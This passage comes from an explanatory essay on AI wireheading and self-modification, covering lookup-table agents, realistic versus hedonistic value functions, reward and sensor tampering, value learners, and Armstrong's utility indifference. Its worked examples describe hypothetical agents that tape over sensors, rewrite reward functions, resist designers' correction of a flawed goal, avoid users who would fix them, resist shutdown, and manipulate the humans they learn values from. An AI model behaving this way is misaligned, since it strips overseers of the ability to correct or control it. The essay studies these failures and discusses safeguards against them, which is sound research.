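- The reward is −1 for the prescribed action and 0 for any other, and the planner takes the action with the *lowest* immediate reward.

The table robot would therefore act the same way whether it wanted clean floors and planned perfectly or wanted dirty floors and planned as badly as possible.

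Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations doesn't rule out the trivial splits, because each one takes hardly any more code to write down than the policy itself, and no split can be much simpler than the policy it produces. This part of their argument is semi-formal, since it relies on measuring simplicity in a "reasonable" programming language. If they are right, we can't tell from an agent's behaviour where its evaluator ends and its selector begins, or whether it has either.

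### A result or a label

Readers of Dewey's draft argued online about whether his construction achieved anything. One critic called it the Texas sharpshooter utility function, after the marksman who shoots at a barn and then paints a target around the holes. To find out which action has utility 1, the maximiser has to run a copy of A. By then it already has its action, so assigning that action utility 1 changes nothing. An observer cannot use the function to predict A either, because calculating the function already requires predicting A.

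A defender replied that the labelling step makes the new machine a utility maximiser, because the machine assigns a number to each possible action and takes the action with the highest number. Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, given enough memory, so the construction works for every computable agent, which was all the proof was meant to show.

Another participant proposed a counterexample. A machine picks X when offered X or Y, Y when offered Y or Z, and Z when offered Z or X. No utilities for X, Y and Z can explain these choices, since X would have to be worth more than Y, Y more than Z, and Z more than X.

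The defender answered that a utility function can also take observations and memories as inputs. Someone who has just eaten a peanut butter sandwich may prefer jam next, so the value of a sandwich can depend on what the person ate before. On this view, picking X from the first pair can be worth 1 while picking X from the third is worth 0. The participant had expected this answer and objected that it merely writes the machine's decision rule into the utility function.

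The defender's construction works only because the utility function can have any inputs at all. The resulting claim fits every possible agent, so we learn nothing about a particular one from it. The cleaning robot's original utility function is more informative because it depends only on whether the floor is clean and whether the robot swept. Anyone who knows that function and how sweeping works can calculate what a maximiser would do with ten steps left instead of two.

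Dewey's construction shows that calling a machine a utility maximiser doesn't tell us whether it has an evaluator that could be wireheaded. We could build his maximiser literally, with a chip that simulates the broken robot and outputs 1 or 0 for each action, and a selector that takes the action with the 1. We could also build a robot that contains only the command "wait", which would behave identically but have no evaluator.

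### A table that wireheads

A robot without an evaluator can still wirehead. Suppose the designer rewards clean readings from the dirt sensor instead of clean floors, and adds a third action, taping over the sensor. Taping subtracts 1 from the reward, has the same effect on the floor as waiting, and makes the sensor read "clean" from then on.

Taping on the first step and waiting on the second is worth 10 − 1 + 10 = 19. The best alternative is to wait on a clean floor and tape on the second step, which is worth 7 + 9 = 16. So the new table has "tape over the sensor" for the first step and "wait" for the second. By the designer's original standard, which counts clean floors, this robot earns 10.9 from a clean floor and −1 from a dirty one, compared with 13 and 5 when it used the first table.

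This robot tapes over its sensor without predicting that the readings will rise or ranking taping above sweeping. The designer did the ranking when calculating the table, and the robot only follows it. If a larger table prescribed taping only after histories in which the robot had read the sensor's manual, the robot could even appear to have discovered the trick itself.

In the earlier example, the future-output rule led the paperclip machine to rewire its scoring chip. If a designer copied that plan into a table robot, the command would have nothing to act on, because the robot has no scoring chip. A fault or an intruder could still overwrite a row of the table, but this would directly replace one action with another, without inflating any estimate of value.

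### Whether limited memory forces an evaluator

Most problems are too large for a complete table. Suppose the cleaning robot checks the floor once a minute for eight hours. Its sensor can send only two readings, "clean" and "dirty", but there are 2^480 possible series of readings, or more than 10^144. The observable universe has roughly 10^80 atoms, so no one will ever build a complete table for this job, let alone for a robot with a camera.

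However, this robot doesn't need the table. If the costs and probabilities stay the same as in the two-step problem, the best policy for all eight hours is "sweep, unless it is the last minute and the floor is clean". This rule gives the same actions as the impossible table would, and it doesn't compute value either.

Whether such a short rule exists depends on the problem. *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (Feng and Zhong, 2023) compares how large a circuit or neural network has to be to represent the best policy, the value of following it from each state, and a model of the problem that includes its rewards.

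In one family of problems, based on working out what a logic circuit outputs, the model and the best policy both fit into small networks with a fixed number of layers, but the values don't. An agent with little memory does better here by storing the policy rather than the values, so the memory limit is a reason to leave out a part that computes value.

In another family, which encodes 3-SAT, only the model is small. 3-SAT is the problem of finding true-or-false settings for many variables that satisfy a long list of conditions at once. Checking a proposed setting is easy, but as far as anyone knows, finding one that works can take an enormous search. A compact agent would probably have to store the conditions and search when given a problem. The part of it that checks candidate settings would then be an evaluator.

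So limited memory can make an evaluator the natural choice, but it doesn't force one in general. Feng and Zhong's results concern exactly optimal policies in small networks with a fixed number of layers. They don't show whether a short rule could do nearly as well, or that every compact program must have a separate part for judging outcomes.

### From behaviour to structure

Scott Garrabrant asked in 2019 whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. *Agent structure problem*, from the research group Dovetail, reports that John Wentworth later popularised his own version of the question and offered a bounty for progress. Dovetail is trying to formalise the conjecture.

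Garrabrant admitted that his question wasn't well specified. He suggested one possible definition, in which an agent-like architecture has a model of the world and a goal, and searches for an output that the model predicts will achieve the goal. He didn't regard giant lookup tables as direct counterexamples, because finding a good table may require an agent-like architecture. The longer form of his conjecture therefore allows the architecture to be in the program, in its causal history, or in the process that brought the program to our attention.

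The cleaning table fits this version because its designer had a model and a goal and compared the options. A commenter asked Garrabrant about the Sphex wasp, which responds the same way whenever it meets the same stimulus, and whether the search had happened during the evolution of its ancestors. Garrabrant replied that he wanted his definition to be general enough to include evolution. Under another reading of the wasp, any process that yields information about outcomes counts as a search and anything that carries information about the world counts as a model, which makes the conjecture much easier to satisfy.

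Other proposed counterexamples raise the question of what counts as agent-like behaviour. A commenter on *Clarifying the agent like structure problem* argued that a pathogen that doesn't evolve can't robustly steer the world, because immune systems adapt and people invent vaccines. A short fixed rule would fail for the same reason, but a complete table wouldn't, because it would have a row for every vaccine.

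Dovetail suggests that if the conjecture is false, some systems could perform reliably across many environments without having the internal structure of an agent, and would therefore be less dangerous. The lookup table that tapes over its sensor gives reason to doubt that such systems would be less dangerous. A system like this does not search for new ways to tamper, but it can still carry out any harmful plan built into it.

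The most relevant theorem is by Richens and colleagues. Their agent receives a goal as an input, and its environment has finitely many states, each reachable from every other. Goals can combine several subgoals in sequence, and the number of subgoals is the goal's depth. If the agent's chance of achieving any goal up to depth *n* is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, its policy fixes an estimate of every transition probability *P* in the environment, with an error of at most

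√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof gives the agent either-or goals. Suppose we want to know how often a clean floor stays clean while a robot waits. We ask the robot to wait on a clean floor ten times, cleaning up in between as necessary, and let it choose between two targets. It can aim for the floor to stay clean at most *k* times or more than *k* times, and its first action commits it to one of them. If the true probability is 0.7, a perfect robot picks "more than 6" (a 65% chance) over "at most 6" (35%), and "at most 7" (62%) over "more than 7" (38%). Its choice switches from "more than *k*" to "at most *k*" as *k* goes from 6 to 7, so we can infer that the probability is about 0.7.

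Deeper goals give better estimates. For a probability of 0.5 and an agent that always has the best possible chance of reaching its goal, the maximum error is about 0.07 at depth 101 and 0.007 at depth 10,001. Richens and colleagues also tested agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee, but the researchers still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. But they also prove that an agent whose goals concern only the next state needs no model.

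*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to randomised agents and to agents that can't see the whole state. The proof for randomised agents requires δ below one half. Cifuentes also shows that a much smaller set of goals is enough for the result, so less general agents must encode a model too.

These results let us recover an agent's predictions but not its utilities. In both papers, the environment has no reward function, and whoever questions the agent supplies the goal. We could learn from the robot's answers that a clean floor stays clean 70% of the time, but not that a clean floor is worth 10. Richens and colleagues describe their method as the missing counterpart to planning, which derives a policy from a model and a goal, and to inverse reinforcement learning, which derives a goal from a policy and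 a model. Their method derives a model from a policy and a goal, so it takes the goal as given.

We can learn from the robot's answers which of two targets it is more likely to hit. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, this is a comparison of expected utilities. But these utilities are defined by the targets we gave the robot, so we can't infer from them whether it has a standing preference of its own.

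The agent doesn't need a separate part for making predictions either. Richens and colleagues claim that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that "world model" remains an ambiguous term, and that even an action policy can be viewed as implicitly containing one. A table with a row for every combination of history and goal would satisfy the theorem's conditions. One could work out how often the floor stays clean from the rows taken together, although no row contains a probability and the machine never predicts anything.

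This is still a stronger result than the good regulator theorem of 1970, which people often cite as proof that anything able to control a system must contain a model of it. According to Richens and colleagues, that theorem shows only that, under strong assumptions, a controller that makes its environment as predictable as possible has a deterministic policy. A machine that always waits also has a deterministic policy, so having one does not require a model.

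## Agents that can rewrite their own utility function

An agent that works out its actions from a stored utility function, rather than reading them from a lookup table, might find a way to replace that function with one that is easier to satisfy. Everitt, Filan and colleagues studied whether a maximising agent would do this. They found that it depends on which utility function the agent uses to score the future, and on whether the agent predicts how the change would affect its later behaviour.

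### Actions with two parts

In their model, every action has one part that acts on the world and another that acts on the agent. For a chess program, the first part is a move, and the second sets the utility function the program will use at the next step. An agent that doesn't modify itself chooses its current function again. In another version of the model, the second part sets the agent's next policy directly.

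The agent can change itself in any way at any step, and it knows what each change does. No real machine has this much control over itself, but the assumption makes a reassuring result stronger, because an agent that rejects every harmful change when all of them are available will also reject them when only a few are. The model leaves out changes that people or the environment make to the agent.

In the version with policies, a policy chooses successors as well as moves. If every policy could be a successor, each policy would be a function with all the policies among its possible outputs, but there are always more functions of that kind than there are policies. Everitt and colleagues avoid this contradiction by having the agent choose from a list of names, such as the texts of computer programs, which leaves some policies without a name. They prove that one can always add a name for an optimal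 policy to the list.

In one example, a chess agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, and its original utility function is the latest reward. Because of a bug in its text interface, the agent can submit a command that sets its utility function to 1 whatever happens on the board.

### Three value functions

Let *h*′ be the history once the agent has acted and received its next percept. The agent's utility function is now *u*ₜ, and *u*ₜ₊₁ is the one it chooses for the next step. Its policy is now π, and πₜ₊₁ is the policy it will really follow after the change. Everitt and colleagues define three ways to value an action:

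Hedonistic value = E[ *u*ₜ₊₁(*h*′) + γ × V(*h*′, π) ]

Ignorant value = E[ *u*ₜ(*h*′) + γ × V(*h*′, π) ]

Realistic value = E[ *u*ₜ(*h*′) + γ × V(*h*′, πₜ₊₁) ]

The hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have chosen by then, while the ignorant and realistic agents score the whole future with their current one. The ignorant agent assumes it will go on acting as it does now even after its utility function changes, whereas the realistic agent predicts how it will act under the new function.

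Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the chess agent earns an average of 0.6 per step by playing honestly. Its expected discounted total is 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6. If it submits the command, every move will look equally good to it, so it will play carelessly and earn 0.1 per step by its original utility function.

| Agent | Scores the future with | Expects to play | Value of honest play | Value of rewriting |
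|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The new function | As it does now | 6 | 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 |
| Ignorant | The current function | As it does now | 6 | 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6 |
| Realistic | The current function | Carelessly | 6 | 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1 |

The hedonistic agent submits the command, the realistic agent doesn't, and the ignorant agent is indifferent. These totals start at the step after the choice. The agent can still make one good move while it changes its function, which raises the realistic agent's total for submitting the command from 1 to 0.6 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.5, still far below the 6 it gets by keeping its function.

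The hedonistic agent values a future by what its utility function will output then, while the other two score that future with their present utility function, as Dewey proposed in reply to Welch. So Dewey's rule is enough to remove the motive for rewriting, but an agent has a reason to refuse a rewrite only if it also foresees its own later behaviour.

### Why two of the agents are unsafe

Everitt and colleagues prove that it is optimal for the hedonistic agent to choose "return 1" at every step, whatever moves it makes, because every step then counts for the maximum of 1. An agent earning 0.99 per step from excellent chess would still rewrite itself, since this would raise its total from 9.9 to 10.

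The theorem also holds for a version of this agent that correctly predicts its careless play, because the new function gives careless play a score of 1 too. Everitt and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning can easily produce agents of this kind, since it is designed to maximise the utility at each step.

How an agent behaves after rewriting its utility function depends on unspecified details. If it expects its utility to stop when somebody switches it off or restores the old function, it has a strong reason to prevent both, and no other goals. If the new function's value doesn't depend on whether the machine is running, the agent has no reason to resist being shut down.

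The theorem about the ignorant agent shows that two policies have the same ignorant value if they differ only in the successor they choose at one step. The agent might therefore choose any successor, including a terrible one. If it broke ties at random and had a 1% chance per step of picking "return 1", it would have a 63% chance of doing so within 100 steps. It could also damage its own circuits without seeing any disadvantage in doing so.

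AIXI has this problem. Its formula assumes that it will choose the best available action at every later step, even after it has burned the chip that chooses its actions. Everitt and colleagues note that agents are typically ignorant in this sense if they were designed on the assumption that they can't modify themselves through their actions. An agent that understands self-modification perfectly well can also be ignorant if its designer gave it the second formula to maximise.

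### Why the realistic agent keeps its goal

A realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy will only adopt policies that are equally good according to its original utility function. More exactly, whatever percepts arrive, each action it chooses has the same value under that function as the action its first policy would have chosen.

The proof is by induction on time steps. The first policy is optimal by assumption. Suppose the policy at some step is optimal, and that one possible successor would choose a suboptimal action after at least one possible percept. The first policy would do at least as well as this successor after every percept, and strictly better after that one. Since the agent assigns every percept a positive probability, choosing this successor has a strictly lower expected value than choosing the first policy. An optimal policy therefore doesn't choose it, so the policy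 at the next step is also optimal.

For example, suppose a successor would play as well as the chess agent does now except after one rare opening, which the agent expects once in 1,000 games. After that opening, the successor's play would be worth 1 instead of 6. Choosing this successor is worth 0.999 × 6 + 0.001 × 1 = 5.995, and staying the same is worth 6. A perfect maximiser rejects the successor, even though the difference is only 0.005.

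The theorem still allows harmless changes. A realistic agent might rewrite its code to run faster, or halve every number in its utility function, since that doesn't alter which moves are best. It might even adopt a policy that would play badly from certain positions, if its own moves ensure those positions never arise. This is why Everitt and colleagues describe the optimal policies as "essentially" non-modifying.

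Realistic agents perform well almost by definition, as the paper acknowledges, because realistic value is the expected utility of what the agent will really do, measured by its original utility function. The theorem adds that the agent stays safe without any penalty for self-modification. This is useful because a penalty that deterred bad changes but allowed good ones would be hard to write. Penalties may also be easy to evade, as Welch recognised about his pain sensors.

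### Omohundro's argument and Hibbard's proof

The theorem formalises an argument that Omohundro made informally in 2008. A system's future actions will serve whatever goal it has then, so the system can expect to serve its present goal better by keeping it. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, describes a malicious arsonist who suggests to a book-loving agent that it should enjoy burning books. If the agent accepted, it would spend its future destroying the books it now values.

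Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, gives the example of a chess robot whose owners want it to play checkers as well. Suppose the robot now plays ten games of chess a day and would play five of chess and five of checkers after the change. It judges the change by its current utility function, which counts only chess, so it prefers ten games to five and resists.

In this argument, a system keeps its goal because doing so helps achieve that goal, so it will give the goal up when that would serve it better. Omohundro suggests that a system that had become very poor might accept payment for adopting a marketer's goals. If the chess robot would otherwise have to shut down, it would compare 5 chess games with none and agree to learn checkers.

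The argument that an agent will resist changes to its goal assumes that the agent foresees how a new goal would change its behaviour and judges that behaviour by its present goal. Everitt and colleagues state both conditions explicitly. A hedonistic agent judges future outcomes by whatever goal it will have then, so even a highly intelligent one would accept a new goal that was easier to satisfy.

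Hibbard had already proved a version of the result in 2012. His agent also chooses an action and a successor at each step, and it modifies itself only if the change is a strict improvement. He assumes that the environment can neither read nor write the agent's program. He argues that if another policy were strictly better, it would have to be strictly better after some observation. But the original policy would choose the best available action and successor after that observation, so no other policy could be strictly better, and the agent never modifies itself.

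This result is weaker because it relies on the rule for settling ties. Hibbard defends the rule by arguing that a change that brings no improvement isn't worth the effort. He is right about the effort, but the rule also makes an ignorant agent look safe. When such an agent compares 6 with 6, it keeps its utility function only because of the rule. If the rewrite also saved electricity worth 0.01, the agent would compare 6 with 6.01 and go ahead. The realistic agent would compare 6 with 1.01 and keep its function. Hibbard shows that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself, whereas the later theorem covers every optimal policy, however it settles ties.

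### When changing the function has other effects

The theorem also assumes that the agent's beliefs and utilities are modification-independent. This means that a change to the agent affects the world only through what the agent does afterwards, and that the utility function doesn't reward or punish the change itself. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues later split this into three conditions:

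- The function is private, so that it affects the world only through the agent's actions.
- It carries no information about how the world works.
- It scores the state of the world and not the function that the agent happens to be storing.

All three can fail. In his talk, Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with a case in which the function isn't private. An agent may be able to deter an attacker by adding a desire for revenge, even at a loss to itself, to its utility function and showing the attacker the new function. Suppose an attack would reduce the chess agent's expected total from 6 to 3, and the new function would prevent the attack without changing how the agent plays. A realistic agent would then adopt it, because its expected total by its current function would be 6 instead of 3. An agent that is short of memory may also gain by deleting parts of a large utility function that it doesn't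 expect to need.

The second condition fails if the agent can learn something by changing its utility function. A robot that isn't sure whether its owner minds broken vases might briefly give itself the goal of breaking them to see how the owner reacts.

Omohundro's oddest case breaks the third condition. A system's utility is the total time for which the utility function stored inside it has the value zero, so its best action is to set the stored function to zero. It makes this choice while judging the future realistically and by its current utility function. Omohundro thinks nobody is likely to design such a system.

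In the revenge and memory cases, the agent rewrites its utility function without wireheading. It does so because it expects to achieve more of what it originally valued, and it gains nothing from the new function's scores.

### Keeping a bad goal

A realistic agent protects its original function even if its designers made a mistake in it. Suppose they discover that the chess agent's function rewards needlessly humiliating opponents, and they want to replace it. If the corrected agent would earn only 0.2 per step as measured by the old function, the agent compares 6 with 2 and resists, for the same reason it refused "return 1".

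It may also remove habits that its designers added. Many learning agents occasionally act at random so that they don't keep false beliefs about the world. Suppose the chess agent moves at random on one step in ten and earns 0.1 instead of 0.6 on those steps. By its current beliefs, the random moves lower its expected total from 6 to 5.5, so it would rewrite itself to stop making them, and it may then never find out if those beliefs are wrong.

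### Agents that optimise imperfectly

No real agent always finds the best action, so *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) examines what happens to agents that come close. The paper defines an ε-optimiser as an agent whose chosen action always has a value within ε of the best available.

An ε-optimiser that can't modify itself never gets worse than this, because it uses the same policy throughout its life. But if it can choose a successor, the successor doesn't have to be an ε-optimiser. Tětek and colleagues prove that by step *t* the expected loss of future utility can be as large as

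min( ε/γ^(*t* − 1), 1/(1 − γ) )

The first term of the bound follows from discounting. A loss of δ at step *t* counts as only γ^(*t* − 1) × δ from the first step, where the agent is willing to lose up to ε, so δ can be as large as ε/γ^(*t* − 1). The second term is the most any agent can lose, since it is the discounted total for an agent that earns 1 at every step. Tětek and colleagues also construct an agent whose loss comes within a factor of γ of this bound, so the guarantee can't be made much stronger.

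If the chess agent has an ε of 0.01, it could choose a successor that plays well until step 60 and then switches to "return 1". Under the original function, the value from step 60 onwards would then be 1 instead of 6. Discounted to the first step, that loss of 5 is 5 × 0.9^59, which is just under 0.01, so the plan is acceptable at the first step. By step 67, the bound allows the agent to lose all value under the original function.

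A more patient agent deteriorates more slowly. With a discount factor of 0.99 and the same ε, the bound at step 60 is only about 0.018.

These losses are averages over possible histories, so the loss in an unlucky history can be much larger. The chess agent could immediately adopt the successor that plays badly after the rare opening, since the expected loss of 0.005 is within its tolerance. If that opening comes up in the next game, the loss is 5.

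Mistakes in what the agent knows don't grow in this way. Suppose an agent optimises perfectly, but its utility function is wrong by up to 0.01 at each step. It might overrate one option by 0.01 and underrate another by 0.01, so it can lose up to 0.02 per step, or 0.2 in total with a discount factor of 0.9. This limit is the same at step 1,000 as at step 1, because the agent chooses only successors that are optimal by its slightly wrong function. Tětek and colleagues find the same pattern for wrong beliefs and for too much impatience. For example, an agent whose beliefs about the next percept are off by up to one percentage point can lose up to about 1.65, and this limit doesn't increase over time.

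So an agent's drive to preserve its goal can keep a small error in the goal from growing, but a small error in how it optimises can destroy the goal altogether. This is a worst case, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every imperfect agent would decline so far or so fast. They assume that the agent can change itself in any way and that nobody corrects it. They also use a simple model of error, with a strict limit on its size. They suggest studying agents that can reason explicitly about their own fallibility.

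How much the result matters also depends on why the agent discounts. If its designers care very little about step 60, they have lost almost nothing by their own standards. But designers often use discounting to make the calculation manageable, in which case they care about step 60 much more than the agent does.

### Tampering with the reward function or with its inputs

The chess agent's original utility function is its latest reward. A realistic version refuses to replace that function, but it could still hack the program that runs the chessboard to send a reward of 1 at every step. Under the agent's current function, this is worth 10, while honest play is worth 6. Everitt, Filan and colleagues note that their theorem doesn't cover this kind of hack, and they use the word "wireheading" only for it.

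Everitt, Hutter and colleagues analyse both kinds of tampering with causal influence diagrams. These have a node for each action, world state, reward and version of the reward function, and an arrow from one node to another wherever the first can directly affect the second. The agent can have a reason to influence something only if a chain of arrows runs from one of its actions, through that thing, to a reward it is trying to maximise. The existence of such a chain doesn't prove that the agent has that reason.

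A standard reinforcement-learning agent receives the reward that the reward function in force at the time computes. One chain of arrows therefore runs from its action to the next reward function and on to the next reward, so it may have a reason to tamper with the function. They propose that the agent should instead score every future state with the reward function it has at the moment of decision. They call this current-RF optimisation and trace it to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that can rewrite any part of itself. If R(*s*; θ) is the reward for state *s* under reward function θ, the agent deciding at step *k* goes from maximising the first of these sums to maximising the second:

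Standard: R(*s*ₖ₊₁; θₖ₊₁) + R(*s*ₖ₊₂; θₖ₊₂) + …

Current reward function: R(*s*ₖ₊₁; θₖ) + R(*s*ₖ₊₂; θₖ) + …

The second sum doesn't determine how the agent predicts its own behaviour. An agent whose function changes may undo its earlier work, which is called time inconsistency. The realistic agent, renamed "TI-considering", takes this into account. A "TI-ignoring" agent, like the ignorant agent of 2016, plans as if it would always follow its present function.

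One comparison of these designs uses a small grid where an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The agent's designers want diamonds, but the initial function mistakenly gives +1 for each rock and −1 for each diamond. The agent can reverse the sign of either number by stepping on a tile. If it visits the user, the user corrects both numbers.

| Agent | Reward function | What it collects |
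|---|---|---|
| Standard | Sets both numbers to +1 | Rocks and diamonds |
| Current function, realistic | Avoids the user and the tiles | Rocks |
| Current function, ignorant | Leaves the tiles alone and lets the user correct it | Diamonds |

With one rock and one diamond in the goal area, the standard agent raises its reward from 0 to 2 by setting both numbers to +1. The realistic agent doesn't tamper, but it keeps its designers' mistake. The ignorant agent ends up with the right goal because it has no reason to avoid the user.

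This makes the ignorant agent look better than it did in the 2016 paper. It is indifferent to changes in its function, so it may damage itself by accident, but it also won't resist a correction. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues say the choice of design depends on whether it is more important to protect the function from accidents or to let users change it. They cite research suggesting that some common learning algorithms already differ in this way: Q-learning, which estimates the value of acting as well as possible from the next step on, tends to ignore changes to its later behaviour, while some forms of SARSA, which learns from the actions it actually takes, tend to account for them.

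Neither design prevents tampering with the inputs. In a second grid, the reward depends on how many diamonds appear in the agent's view of the goal area, and the agent can see only four squares at a time. It can step on another tile to add a fake diamond to its view, like a small picture taped to the lens. It gets the most reward by filling all four squares with fakes and then looking at the goal area, which it can do without changing the reward function.

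A reward function that depends on the whole history of actions and observations could prevent this. It could reward the agent only for taking one step up and one step right and then stopping, which is the best way to deliver the diamond. This works for the same reason as Dewey's construction and has the same drawback, which is that a designer who already knows the right actions could program them directly.

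Hibbard's method, in which the reward depends on the agent's beliefs about the diamonds, is more practical, but it means the agent can also affect its reward by changing its predictive model. Suppose the agent stores its confidence that a diamond is in the goal area as the first of two numbers, so that (0.9, 0.1) means it is 90% sure. If a new version of the model stores the numbers in the opposite order, the same belief becomes (0.1, 0.9) and the reward function reads it as 10%, so the reward can change even though nothing has happened to the diamonds.

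Everitt, Hutter and colleagues deal with this by applying the same rule to the model. The agent predicts and scores the future with its current model, so it gains nothing by switching to one that would make the reward function evaluate its beliefs incorrectly. They show that an ignorant agent of this kind has no reason to influence its future models if the reward function is fixed and the models affect the world only through the agent's actions. A realistic agent may have a reason to preserve its model so that it keeps pursuing the same goal.

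The reward function must still interpret the current model correctly. If it misclassifies some unusual belief as the belief that the diamonds are in place, the agent can earn the reward by acquiring that unusual belief, without tampering with its reward function or its model.

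## Agents that learn their utility function from evidence

A realistic agent protects its utility function even if its designers made a mistake in it, and mistakes are likely. Everitt and Hutter point out that nobody has defined a goal like making humans happy as clearly as the rules of chess define a win. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) say that human preferences are too complex to codify. They argue that a sufficiently capable AI that pursues a fixed objective about outcomes in a complex environment will tend to cause a catastrophe, though they accept that most known cases of AIs exploiting a flawed objective were harmless and that designers can usually fix the objective afterwards.

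An agent can instead learn its utility function as it goes along. Its designers then don't need to write the function in advance, but the agent can wirehead in a new way, by influencing the evidence it learns from without changing its own code.

### Dewey's value learner

Dewey proposed value learners in the same 2011 paper as the observation-utility maximiser. A value learner has a pool of candidate utility functions and a rule that gives each candidate *u* a probability P(*u* | *h*) after any history *h*. It chooses

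*a*ₖ = arg max(*a*ₖ) Σ(*h*) P(*h* | *a*ₖ) × Σ(*u*) P(*u* | *h*) × *u*(*h*)

The second sum is the average utility of a history over all the candidates, each weighted by the probability it would have at the end of that history rather than the probability it has now. *Value learning* compares the agent to AIXI, but the agent is uncertain about its goal as well as its environment. The designers don't need to know the right utility function, but Dewey says they must specify what counts as evidence about it. *Reward/value learning for reinforcement learning* generalises this by defining any method of learning a reward as a rule that maps histories to probabilities over reward functions.

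*Value learners & wireheading*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a drone that has to bring you a sandwich but doesn't know whether you are at home or at work. Suppose that delivering to the right place has a utility of 1, delivering to the wrong place has a utility of 0, and finding out where you are reduces utility by 0.1. The drone's expected utility is then 0.5 if it guesses and 0.9 if it finds out first.

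The drone values finding out first at 0.9 only if it uses the probabilities it will have afterwards. By its current probabilities, a delivery to either place is worth 0.5 whatever it learns, so finding out first is worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. Guessing is worth 0.5, so the drone guesses. A value learner therefore can't judge the future only by its current opinion of what is valuable.

This sounds like the future-output rule, which led the paperclip machine to rewire its scoring chip. The difference is that P(*u* | *h*) is a fixed rule in the formula, whereas the chip's output depended on the state of the chip. We can combine the rule and the candidates into one function:

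*U*(*h*) = Σ(*u*) P(*u* | *h*) × *u*(*h*)

*U* never changes, so a value learner is an observation-utility maximiser with a particular utility function, and it gains nothing by rewriting its code to output a higher number.

But *U* depends on the evidence in the history, and the agent's actions can affect that evidence. The LessWrong post describes a program that has to flag pictures of the digit 9. People tell it which decisions were right, and a neural network learns from their answers how to score later decisions. If the program judges its actions by the scores a future version of the network will give, it has a reason to influence the people. The post's test is whether the program would press a magic button that rewrites human brains. Suppose honest flagging would score 0.8 on average, and pressing the button would raise the average to 1 by making people approve of every decision. The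 program would press it, so its design is unsafe even if no such button exists.

The post proposes that the program predict its evidence with a model in which its actions don't influence people's answers. The model doesn't need to be accurate. The program would still have a reason to learn, for example by playing practice rounds that don't count towards its score, but it would expect no benefit from the button. The post describes this as "a sort of weird doublethink", but notes some resemblance to how people reason about moral information.

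Approximating an ideal agent by limiting how many steps ahead it can plan causes a further problem. Suppose an agent cares only about the next three years and takes out a loan that it must repay after that. Two years later, the repayment will fall within its planning period, so it will stop spending and start to save. By its present standards, saving is a waste, so it does better now by changing itself to ignore anything after the original three years. A value learner with a fixed planning limit has a similar reason to interfere with its later self, even if it would have none with unlimited foresight.

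### Cake or death

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, studies agents that manipulate how they learn their values. Some of the methods he lists are subtle, such as questioning people who are tired, asking leading questions, or choosing between two versions of a moral dilemma that people tend to answer differently. He also lists bribing or threatening the people who answer.

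His main example, borrowed from a comedy sketch, is an agent that can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. It assigns 50% probability to the view that only cakes are valuable and 50% to the view that only deaths are. It can ask its programmer which view is right, and it will believe the answer.

| How the agent judges the future | What it expects to hear | Value of asking | Value of not asking |
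|---|---|---|---|
| By its present probabilities | Either answer, equally likely | 1 | 1.5 |
| By its later probabilities | Either answer, equally likely | 2 | 1.5 |
| By its later probabilities | "Cake" | 1 | 1.5 |

If the agent doesn't ask, it causes three deaths, for an expected utility of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If it asks, it will make one cake or cause three deaths with equal probability. Judged by its present probabilities, each result counts for half its full value, so asking has an expected utility of 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1. Dewey's formula corrects this by counting each result in full, because the agent will value whatever it ends up making. Asking then has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.

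The last row shows the remaining problem. The agent has worked out that the programmer will say "cake", but it would rather not hear this because deaths are easier to produce. If it could instead make three cakes or one death, asking would be worth 3 and not asking 1.5, so it would give up almost 1.5 to hear the same answer.

The agent is certain what the answer will be, yet it hasn't changed its mind. Bayesian reasoning about facts doesn't allow this. If you are sure that tomorrow's weather report will convince you it is going to rain, you should be convinced already. Armstrong requires the same of beliefs about value. For every candidate *u* and every action *a*,

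E[ later probability of *u*, given *a* ] = present probability of *u*

He calls this conservation of expected ethics. The agent can still learn. If it doesn't know what the programmer will say, its probability for cake will rise to 100% or fall to 0%, and the average is still 50%. But if it knows the answer will be "cake", the average is 100%, so its present probability must be 100% too, and it bakes the cake whether it asks or not.

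Armstrong found a gap in this condition. Suppose an agent doesn't know whether it should make cake or something else. It can make three of one or one of the other, and it will learn which is easier before it acts, so it expects a utility of 1.5. If a reliable source is about to tell it that the harder option is the right one, listening would reduce its expected utility to 1. The agent therefore avoids the source, even though listening wouldn't change its average probability that cake is right, because cake is equally likely to be the harder or the easier option.

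He closes the gap by requiring the equation to hold given any fact. If deaths are easy, listening would reduce the probability that deaths are valuable to zero, so that probability must already be zero whenever deaths are easy. He admits that it isn't clear how to build such an agent, and that the condition may be too strong to be useful.

### Indifference to a change of values

Armstrong also proposes a cruder design that doesn't assign probabilities to values. The agent maximises one utility function, *u*, until it receives a signal to switch to another, *v*. At that point its utility becomes

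*v* − E[ *v*, if it switches ] + E[ *u*, if it doesn't switch ]

The chess agent that resisted correction expected a utility of 6 if it kept its old function. Suppose it expects 4 under the new function. With Armstrong's rule, its expected utility after the correction is 4 − 4 + 6 = 6, the same as if it kept the old function, so it has no reason to resist. If another function would give it 9, it would still expect 9 − 9 + 6 = 6 after switching, so it has no reason to influence which function it gets either.

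The last term makes sense only if there is some chance that the agent doesn't switch, so Armstrong sends the signal through a random process that almost always transmits it but has a tiny chance of blocking it permanently.

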